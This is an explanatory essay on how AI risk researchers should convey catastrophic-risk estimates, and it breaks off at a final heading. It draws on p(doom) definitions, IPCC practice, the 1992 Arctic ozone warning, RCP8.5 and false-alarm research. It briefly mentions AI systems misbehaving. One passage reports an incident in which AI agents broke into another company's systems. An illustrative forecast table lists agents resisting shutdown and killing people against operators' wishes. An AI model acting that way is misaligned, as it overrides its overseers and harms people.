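# Should AI Risk Researchers Communicate Central Estimates or Worst-Case Tails?

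## What a central estimate and a worst-case tail are

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) put the probability that it causes a global catastrophe anywhere from below 1% to above 90%, and no scientific method exists to determine who is right. Governments and journalists still ask for an answer, and the evidence alone does not determine what each expert should tell them.

A researcher who thinks there is about a 15% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century has one minute with a government minister. She could say that AI will most likely not cause one. She could describe the worst outcome she cannot rule out, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems and most people die. She could report that her colleagues' estimates range from almost zero to near-certainty, or she could give her own 15%. All of these statements are consistent with what she believes. But a minister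 who hears only that things will most likely be fine will probably move on to other business, and one who hears only the worst outcome may want to halt AI development. Climate scientists have argued over the same choice for decades, so their record is the obvious place to look for evidence.

The choice became a public matter in September 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was backing a colleague's resignation post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that a figure like 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the lab compare the figure with the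 risk they would accept from an aeroplane.

### What p(doom) measures

Such a number is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People differ on what counts as comparable. Some mean only literal extinction, while others, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Either could happen without extinction. Survivors could rebuild a collapsed civilisation, and people could live comfortably after permanently losing any say over their future.

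Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses four broad approaches, only one of which is extinction. Nick Bostrom's widely used definition covers both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. By that standard, a future in which humans keep one star and AI systems take the remaining galaxies is an existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a good result. A contributor to *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a LessWrong forum discussion, therefore treats "existential risk", "doom" and "extinction" as three terms with different meanings.

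One person's probability estimate can more than double depending on the definition used. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, published separate probabilities for several outcomes in 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets them out. In these estimates, "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

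| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover, 9% through other causes such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% other deaths, 15% other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

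Christiano could truthfully give 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom), depending on which outcomes he counted, and public lists of such figures give it as 50%. His 20% is for the death of "most humans", by which he meant more than half, so it is not strictly a probability of extinction. A smaller estimate can change just as much. The LessWrong essay *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. It puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8%. Counting both gives a p(doom) of about 10%.

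A p(doom) estimate also depends on the period it covers and the conditions it assumes. Someone who believes that current methods will never produce human-level AI, but that such AI would be very hard to control, can consistently give a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build already allows for the precautions he expects people to take; with no effort at prevention, he would raise it to about 50%. For such reasons, Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), urges people to drop the term and name the class of events they mean. This is sound advice, but few people who quote these numbers follow it.

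### Central estimates and tails

A central estimate is the middle of a set of possibilities or opinions. The speaker needs to specify which set and which kind of middle (the median, the mean or the most likely value), because these can be far apart when the set is lopsided. Suppose an expert is 90% confident in a picture of AI in which the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and gives the remaining 10% to a picture in which the risk is 60%. The median and the most likely value are both 1%, but the mean is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. For a single decision, the relevant figure is 6.9%, because that is the expert's overall probability of catastrophe. If she reports "about 1%" as her central estimate, she understates that probability by a factor of about seven.

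"Tail" is harder, because people use the word for things that have little to do with one another.

In the ordinary statistical sense, the tail is an outcome tail, meaning the severe outcomes at the unlikely end of one forecaster's probability distribution. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of highly autonomous AI, separates the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity, and warns that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic even when the harm would be extreme. A researcher who tells the minister about an event she thinks is 2% likely is talking about the outcome tail.

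Uncertainty about the probability itself also has a high end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Both figures refer to the same catastrophe, so the 25% means it is more probable, not that it is worse. The 60% in the invented example above is the same kind of figure. Christiano has said that his answers vary between about 33% and 66% from day to day, and that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant figure of precision.

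The expert spread is the range of probabilities that different experts give for the same event. At the high end, Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Yampolskiy's figure describes what he expects to happen, so a newspaper that prints it as "the worst case" misrepresents his central estimate as a remote possibility. It is also a mistake to read the spread as a probability distribution. If a tenth of experts think catastrophe is more likely than not, that doesn't mean catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance.

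### When catastrophe is the central case

AI researchers disagree about which outcomes belong in the tail, although most arguments about tails are made as if everyone agreed. The median answer in the research group AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% chance of catastrophe, which puts catastrophe in the tail. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a figure above 80% in 2023, which makes catastrophe the central case and puts survival on good terms in the tail.

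If a central estimate means the outcome each thinks most likely, a rule to communicate central estimates requires one of them to reassure the minister and the other to raise the alarm. If the rule is to communicate the worst plausible outcome, they may well say the same thing. A rule about communication cannot give the public one consistent message while the people who apply it disagree this much about the world. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded such a split among experts on loss of control. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

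The term "central estimate" is also harder to apply to a catastrophe, which either happens or does not, than to global warming, a quantity whose forecast has a middle. For a catastrophe, the term can mean either the most likely outcome or the probability itself. The most likely outcome is "no catastrophe" whether an expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 45%, but it becomes "catastrophe" at 51%. An expert can avoid this problem by giving the probability ("I think it is 45%").

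Some experts even give estimates on both sides of the line. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, put the risk above 50% on his own impression and at 10% to 20% all things considered. Others give a conditional estimate. The 2.6% essay disputes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They regard extinction as close to guaranteed if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, but think a global ban could prevent it. Whether catastrophe is their central case for the actual future depends on how likely they think a ban is.

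### Assessment bodies, likely ranges and scenarios

An assessment body is a panel of experts that summarises evidence for governments. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which aims to inform decisions without prescribing policy. The IPCC uses calibrated language, a fixed set of terms that each stand for a stated range of probability or level of confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so a likely range is one the IPCC judges at least 66% likely to contain the true value. For the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, it gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, and a very likely range (at least 90%) of 2°C to 5°C. Anything above 5°C belongs to the outcome tail. The IPCC has high confidence in the 2°C end of the very likely range but only medium confidence in the 5°C end, so its knowledge is weakest where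 the damage would be greatest. Its category of "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes includes both events whose probability is low and events whose probability is not well known, so it combines the outcome tail with uncertainty about the probability.

A scenario differs from both a central estimate and a worst-case tail. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines it as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached, whereas a forecast gives the outcome its makers consider most likely. An emissions scenario can be used to estimate how much the world would warm if it burned a given amount of coal, without predicting that it will burn that much. Readers often assume a probability anyway and mistake a severe scenario for a forecast.

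AI has two recent counterparts to the IPCC. One is the International AI Safety Report, which governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, advised on its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which makes no policy recommendations. The report includes both scenarios and forecasts. It describes four "plausible" paths for AI progress to 2030, without assigning probabilities to them, and also gives numerical estimates from forecasters.

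The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members. The panel published a *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, and its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose their authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

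The two sources define "loss of control" differently. For Bengio and colleagues, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel uses a broader definition, under which it is enough that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That definition comes from its brief on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A probability estimated under one definition therefore doesn't carry over to the other. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

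### Four positions

People give the researcher four kinds of advice about what to say in her minute with the minister. Some tell her to lead with the most likely outcome, arguing that experts who dwell on remote disasters distort policy and lose the trust they will need later. Others tell her to lead with the plausible worst case, the most severe outcome that known mechanisms and evidence do not rule out, arguing that governments exist partly to guard against it. A third group wants her to give the whole range, with probabilities and confidence levels where the evidence supports them, so that elected officials rather than scientists decide how much risk to accept. A fourth group wants her to say what she herself believes, as plainly as she would to a colleague, even if her view is far from that of other experts.

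## The case for leading with the most likely outcome

People who advise researchers to tell ministers what will most likely happen give four reasons. First, a minister who hears that AI could kill most people, with no probability attached, will probably take it as a prediction, because people don't usually bring up things they don't expect. Second, adding a number doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can give a trustworthy probability for an event without precedent. Third, ministers and newspapers have limited attention, so time spent on extinction leaves less for surveillance or lost jobs. Fourth, the public stops believing people whose warnings don't come true, even when a later warning is right.

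If all this holds, researchers should describe the future they expect and leave remote dangers for a longer conversation. Two computer scientists have argued carefully for the claim about probabilities. The claim about credibility concerns how audiences behave, so it can be checked against failed warnings.

### Probabilities without a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object to governments using these forecasts to restrict what people may do. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or ask forecasters to stop publishing. A democratic government owes its citizens reasons, so if it bans the open release of AI models because a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, she has to be able to explain where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways she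 might do that, and think all three fail for AI.

A researcher could estimate the risk from past cases, as a car insurer does from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a comparison group a reference class. For extinction through AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether humans would lose control of it.

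She could also reason from a model, but nobody has one for AI comparable to the one astronomers use for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. With data from nuclear weapons tests, they can even estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are far shakier than the astronomers', and the answer wouldn't settle whether people could control such an AI.

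That leaves her own judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that these figures differ by at least a factor of 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

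Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why track records, the normal way to choose between forecasters, don't work for rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F reports the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. F and G differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability under 1%, where F's average advantage is on the order of 0.01. Over all events, F therefore leads by about 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast. Luck moves the scores far more than that, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so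 showing that F is better would take something like a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are exaggerated. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Scoring rules can also push estimates up. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to report the upper part of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom.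 That principle is defensible for governments, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high, and their own argument implies that nobody can know whether they are.

A common reply is that a government that refuses to estimate a risk still acts as if it had an estimate. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, the programme is worth its cost when *p* × 0.5 × $100 trillion exceeds $10 billion, which is true for any *p* above 0.02%. A government that rejects the programme as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.02%, and that assumption is harder to criticise if nobody has written it down.

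Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the 0.5 is as uncertain as the *p*. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might reduce the danger, but it might also add to it by leaving everyone dependent on a handful of systems with the same weaknesses. They therefore prefer measures that help whatever the risk turns out to be, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. A reader asked in the comments how, if forecasts are so unreliable, they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The reader also thought policies should be helpful if the risk is high, and not only if it is negligible.

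The objection has merit, because some of the measures they favour do depend on the probability. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), recommends cautiously promoting open release of AI models, while conceding that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. Recommending that requires a view on how likely a superintelligence is.

The longer essay is also the best example of leading with the most likely outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people still in control. They call this "the median outcome" and say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. They call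 catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

A median without probabilities leaves out what the minister most needs to know. She can accept every word of the essay and still not know whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 45%. The essay's authors have since said more about what could change their forecast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will, among other things, test how close AI is to such a break. They still expect slow human institutions to set the pace of change, but they now want early warning in case they are wrong.

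Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophes. Governments that treat bioterrorism as an AI problem may also neglect older defences, such as controls on dangerous materials. But Narayanan and Kapoor add that if worries about AI finally persuaded governments to invest in pandemic prevention, that would be good. So even on their account, warnings about extreme dangers can draw attention to more ordinary ones.

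### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

The ozone layer in the upper atmosphere shields the ground from ultraviolet light. By the mid-1980s, chlorine from industrial chemicals called CFCs was destroying much of it over Antarctica every spring, and scientists wondered whether the same could happen in the north, where far more people live. In January 1992, research aircraft and a new satellite found that the air over the Arctic contained very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a form of chlorine that attacks ozone. The American Institute of Physics' *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992) gives a peak of 1,500 parts per trillion, compared with about 20 in a normal summer at middle latitudes. Over large areas, there was enough chlorine monoxide to destroy 1% of the ozone per day.

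At a press conference on 3 February, NASA scientists said that an ozone hole might open that spring and cover most of Canada, northern New England and northern Europe, according to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter. But in *UARS shows high ozone depletion over populated area*, a statement from JPL, the NASA laboratory behind the satellite measurements, scientists explained that a hole would depend on how long chlorine monoxide levels stayed high.

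Politicians acted before anyone knew whether an ozone hole would form over the Northern Hemisphere. According to NASA's history of its ozone work (2023), the Senate voted 96 to 0 to speed up the end of CFC production. On 11 February 1992, President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. Senator Al Gore spoke of an ozone hole over Kennebunkport, Maine, where Bush had his holiday home, and *Time* put the vanishing ozone on its cover.

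No hole formed. The thin clouds that turn chlorine into its ozone-destroying form need air colder than about −78°C. That winter the Arctic was cold enough only at intervals during 39 days, compared with 68 in an average year. The cold had broken in mid-January, more than two weeks before the press conference, but the satellite's orbit did not let it observe the region again until February. By then chlorine monoxide had fallen by more than half. The scientists had therefore based their warning on measurements that were already going out of date. On 30 April they announced that there had been no hole, though about 20% of the ozone had gone at altitudes of 16 to 17 kilometres. They thought a larger loss was very likely in some colder winter.

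The *Washington Times* ran a column headed "NASA Cries Wolf on Ozone", and the *Wall Street Journal* called the affair a blow to the agency's credibility. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) accused NASA of frightening the public to support its budget request, and quoted an unnamed NASA scientist who thought the agency had "jumped the gun". Some government scientists also criticized NASA. David Hofmann of NOAA, the federal weather and oceans agency, thought NASA should have said that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo might have made the year unusual. The expedition looked for an effect from the eruption and found no substantial one in the Arctic.

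The episode supports the premise about listeners more strongly than its supporters need, because the scientists had stated their condition. NASA never forecast a hole over Kennebunkport, but many people blamed the agency for the phrase, and a NASA scientist had to tell reporters that there was no such hole and never had been.

The ozone episode gives less support to the premise about credibility. In 1995 a Republican congressman introduced a bill to delay the CFC ban until 2000. If the false alarm had ruined the scientists' standing, it should have shown then, when both houses of Congress had a new and sympathetic majority. But the bill failed, and so did most attempts to cut NASA's research. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who had led its ozone work, had by then moved to a post in the White House. The scientists also had much stronger evidence, since three years of satellite data had tied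 the Antarctic hole to man-made chlorine. That evidence may have made up for an embarrassing forecast, and AI researchers can't count on getting evidence as good.

The colder winter came in 2010–11. *Climate change prediction*, a 2013 study by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues of whether climate scientists exaggerate, records that Arctic ozone fell to its lowest measured level after an unusually long cold spell. NASA compared the resulting hole with those seen in some years over Antarctica. The warning had correctly identified the mechanism but predicted the wrong year.

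Brysse and colleagues think the failed warning did the most harm by making scientists less willing to speak out. They quote a NASA spokesman who said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell", and argue that an agency that waits for the complete story will one day warn too late. The quotation is slightly weaker evidence than they suggest. According to NASA's history, some of the agency's own scientists had asked for an interim report on newer findings, and the spokesman was explaining why it would not publish one. The findings by then were reassuring, so in this case caution delayed a correction. But the affair was still remembered in 2009, when Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientific assessments follow a "crying wolf principle" and that some published climate projections were milder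 than what scientists privately expected. Gavin Schmidt, another climate scientist, doubts that such reticence is general. If Shanklin is right, the failed warning had a bigger effect on scientists' willingness to speak than on the public's willingness to listen.

### RCP8.5, the worst case that became "business as usual"

NASA's warning failed within three months. The emissions scenario known as RCP8.5 took 15 years, and here scientists did much of the mislabelling themselves.

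Researchers created RCP8.5 in 2011 as one of four possible futures to feed into climate models. It assumed that the world would triple its carbon dioxide emissions by 2100 and burn five times as much coal, which would warm the planet by nearly 5°C. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains that the scenario's designers wanted it to represent the high end of the "baseline" scenarios, which assume no new climate policy. RCP8.5 sat at about the 90th percentile of the baselines then available. The lowest baselines had emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, a much milder scenario in the same set.

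Many people nevertheless came to call it "business as usual", as if the world were heading there. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. In *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026), Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, gives a deeper reason: the IPCC and the scientists around it have been reluctant to say how likely each scenario is. Users had to guess the likelihoods themselves, and many got them wrong.

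The criticism of RCP8.5 came from inside the field. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, a scenario in which people turn coal into motor fuel once the oil runs out. In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. By then, the White House had already dismissed a 2018 climate report by 13 federal agencies partly because it included the scenario, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is 'implausible'* (2026).

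In April 2026 ScenarioMIP, an international group that designs scenarios for climate models, dropped the high-emissions scenario. It judged such high emissions to have "become implausible", given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. ScenarioMIP is not part of the IPCC, although the IPCC relies on its work. President Trump ignored this distinction when he wrote on 17 May, as Eos reported, that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong.

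Climate scientists answered that a worst case was never a forecast. Morris compared it to insurance, which people buy against disasters they don't expect. RCP8.5 was designed in that spirit, and an engineer deciding the height of a sea wall needs such a scenario, but scientists did not always use it that way. A Trump administration report said in 2025 that academic papers as well as newspapers had treated RCP8.5 as the expected future, giving research on climate damage a "bias towards alarm". Hausfather told reporters it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read the scenario as business as usual.

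The mistake also exaggerated progress. Expected warming for 2100 appears to have fallen by 1.7°C when measured against RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues think the average of the old baselines, about 3.5°C, is a fairer starting point. ScenarioMIP's new middle scenario reaches 2.8°C, an improvement of about 0.7°C from that average.

Extreme warming remains possible even without the dropped scenario. Hausfather and colleagues find about a 2% chance of 4°C or more by 2100 even if emissions follow the new middle path, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. A new high scenario reaches about 3.3°C by 2100 and roughly matches RCP8.5's warming by 2150.

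RCP8.5 is probably the best evidence that people mistake an unlabelled worst case for a prediction, since even specialists did. It also supports a different remedy from the one these advocates propose. Labelling the scenario "about the 90th percentile of futures without climate policy" would have prevented much of the confusion without removing the worst case. The scenario did give opponents something to quote, but it is harder to say whether it reduced trust in climate science, because the loudest of those opponents already called global warming a hoax.

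### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Weather warnings offer better data, since forecasters issue thousands of them and about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. This fits the cry-wolf theory, but the areas may have differed in other ways that affected casualties, and casualty figures don't measure what people believed.

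Surveys that ask people directly have produced different results. For a 2019 paper, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual rate of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter. Respondents also misjudged that rate, generally believing the warnings were more accurate than they are, and people are unlikely to lose faith in warnings because of errors they haven't noticed. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied evacuation after hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the Carolinas in 1996, and similarly found that an earlier false alarm had little to do with who evacuated the next time.

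Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the idea in a laboratory in 2015. Their participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and faced a heavy penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer aid gave advice, and the experimenters varied how often it recommended salt unnecessarily. Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference.

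These studies suggest that people forgive a fair number of false alarms, but that very frequent ones do some harm. Applying that to AI is risky. People in tornado country know that tornadoes are real because some of the warnings come true, but someone who warns of human extinction can never point to an earlier warning that did.

Critics of AI warnings most often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation, and released increasingly large versions over the following months. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some researchers thought this a wise precaution, while much of the industry was dismissive. OpenAI had released the full model by November, according to the student newspaper RubicOnline (2026). OpenAI reported at the time that it had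 seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics consider this the first of many false alarms from AI companies, and some now also call AI 2027, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, a false alarm.

GPT-2 was a poor test of whether the fear was justified, since OpenAI chose a gradual release so that it could stop if trouble appeared. It is more useful as a test of credibility, because in April 2026 Anthropic also withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the ground that it was too good at finding security flaws. More than 40 technology companies accepted access to the model to secure their own software, whereas the cry-wolf theory implies that they should have ignored the warning. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had thousands of actual flaws in operating systems and web browsers as evidence. The companies seem to have judged the warning by that evidence and paid little attention to how the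 previous one had turned out.

### What a failed warning proves

Suppose the researcher tells the minister that there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and ten years pass without one. Her estimate made this the most likely result, so it counts only slightly against her and doesn't prove her wrong. A colleague who said 0.1% gave 99.9% to what happened, while she gave 95%, so the odds between them shift in his favour by a factor of 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. Someone who said 90% gave only 10% to what happened, so the odds between that person and the colleague shift in the colleague's favour by a factor of about ten. Even if the researcher issues twenty 5% warnings about unrelated dangers, there is a 36% chance that none of them comes true (0.95^20).

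Astronomers rely on this logic. In early 2025 they estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements ruled out an impact, but the 2% had correctly reflected what they knew at the time.

The researcher can take comfort from this arithmetic, but it should also worry her. If ten years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against a 5% estimate, they do little to show whether 5% was far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor make this complaint about tail probabilities in general.

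Whether audiences follow the logic seems to depend on whether they are told the probability. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, participants who saw the probability of frost alongside the advice followed it more often and made better decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms had done neither. The newspapers of 1992 had no such number. NASA's scientists had said that an ozone hole might form but seem never to have said how likely they thought it was. When the spring passed without one, nobody could tell whether they had thought the chance was 10% or 90%.

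## The case for leading with the worst plausible outcome

People who want the researcher to lead with the worst plausible outcome compare the minister to a homeowner buying fire insurance. Part of her job is to guard against losses the country could not recover from, even if they are unlikely.

The climate scientist Rowan Sutton uses the fire insurance comparison to criticise his own field. In *Climate science needs to take risk assessment much more seriously* (2019), he argues that decision makers ask both what is likely and how bad things could get, but that the IPCC's physical scientists have worked almost entirely on what is likely. In their 2013 report, they said it was "very unlikely" that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, would collapse this century, but gave no information about what a collapse would do.

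A common measure of risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, so likelihood alone is not enough to judge a risk. Sutton (2018), in *ESD Ideas*, thinks policymakers take phrases like "very unlikely" as a cue to ignore the outcome. The IPCC uses the same kind of phrase for good and bad surprises. In 2013 it called a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) below 1°C "extremely unlikely" and one above 6°C "very unlikely", although only the second would be a disaster.

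### Where most of the expected loss lies

Suppose a new technology has three possible outcomes, with losses in any unit you like.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 1 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Serious | 25% | 5 | 1.25 | 18% |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 100 | 5.00 | 72% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.95 | 100% |

The most likely outcome is a loss of 1, but the expected loss is 6.95. An adviser who gives only a likely range (at least 66% probability) could include only the mild outcome and leave out 90% of the expected loss. Even if she extends the range to cover 95% of the probability, she leaves out 72%.

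The economist John Quiggin finds a similar pattern in climate change. *The importance of 'extremely unlikely' events* (Quiggin, 2018) gives three reasons the tail matters so much: warming rises in proportion to climate sensitivity, damage rises faster than warming, and a lost dollar hurts people more when they are poorer. Quiggin puts the tail's share of the expected loss at around half or more in a summary for general readers, *why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018). He also points out that the IPCC's "extremely unlikely" covers anything up to 5%, which includes most of the dangers people insure against, such as a car crash.

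But the arithmetic depends heavily on the 5%. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.5% instead, and the other 4.5 percentage points go to the mild outcome, the catastrophe's share of the expected loss falls from 72% to 20%. So anyone who leads with the worst case because of its expected loss needs at least a rough estimate of its probability.

Sutton proposes that the IPCC describe a "physically plausible high-impact scenario" for a few important quantities. Each scenario would have to fit all the available evidence, be much more damaging than the likely range, and have a probability between 0% and 10%. Sutton would not try to be more precise than that, because no method can quantify the effect of processes that are missing from every climate model. Scientists would then state separately how likely the scenario is and what would follow if it happened. For example, they would say that a climate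 sensitivity above 6°C is very unlikely, but that it would very likely push warming well above 2°C by 2100 under every emissions scenario except the lowest.

A band from 0% to 10% may be precise enough for climate scientists, who at least agree on much of the physics, but for AI it contains much of the disagreement. It would cover both a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 and the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey, who said 5%.

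### Plotting the probability of harm over time

Simon Sharpe's *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know* (2019) argues that advisers should say how likely the worst outcome is over time, rather than only predict the most likely change. It imagines a frog in a pot of slowly heating water. The frog's science adviser says the water will be about 2°C warmer in five minutes, so the frog stays. A better adviser would say that the chance of boiling to death is 1% within five minutes and 100% within twenty.

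A risk involves a probability, an impact and a time, but a simple graph must fix one of them to show the other two. Most climate graphs fix the probability by showing the most likely warming for each year, which leaves out less likely but worse outcomes. A graph that fixes the year at 2100 leaves out whatever comes later. Sharpe would fix the impact, because some impacts are more natural thresholds than any year or percentage. Safety rules already fix the impact when they set the highest tolerable probability that a building collapses or an insurer goes bankrupt.

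Sharpe's example is warming of 7°C, roughly the level at which parts of the world would become too hot and humid for the human body. Under RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, the probability of passing that level is low this century but then rises quickly to more than 50%. By Sharpe's rough count, the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts had 26 figures that graphed impact over time and only four that graphed probability over time.

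An AI version might look like the table below. The figures are invented, and a real version would need forecasts from named experts.

| Event | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents keep running for a week after their developer tries to shut them down | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| AI agents kill over 1,000 people against their operators' wishes | 1% | 6% | 20% |
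| Humans permanently lose control of AI systems | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |

If the minister asked only for the most likely outcome, the answer in every column would be that humans keep control, and she would not learn that the probability of losing it rises twentyfold. The table also avoids the confusion over p(doom) because it ties every number to a named event and a date. The public can check the forecasts in the top row within a few years, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can test predictions of extinction.

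The hard part is choosing the rows. Sharpe found that the main obstacle was having to start with a subjective question, "what is it that we wish to avoid?", which policymakers can't answer well until scientists have told them something about the dangers. He suggests that the two groups answer it together. Where nobody can give a number, he would use words, as the British government does when it rates the terrorist threat from "low" to "critical". Climate scientists can calculate many of their curves from models, whereas an AI curve would rest mostly on judgement.

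### Weitzman's dismal theorem

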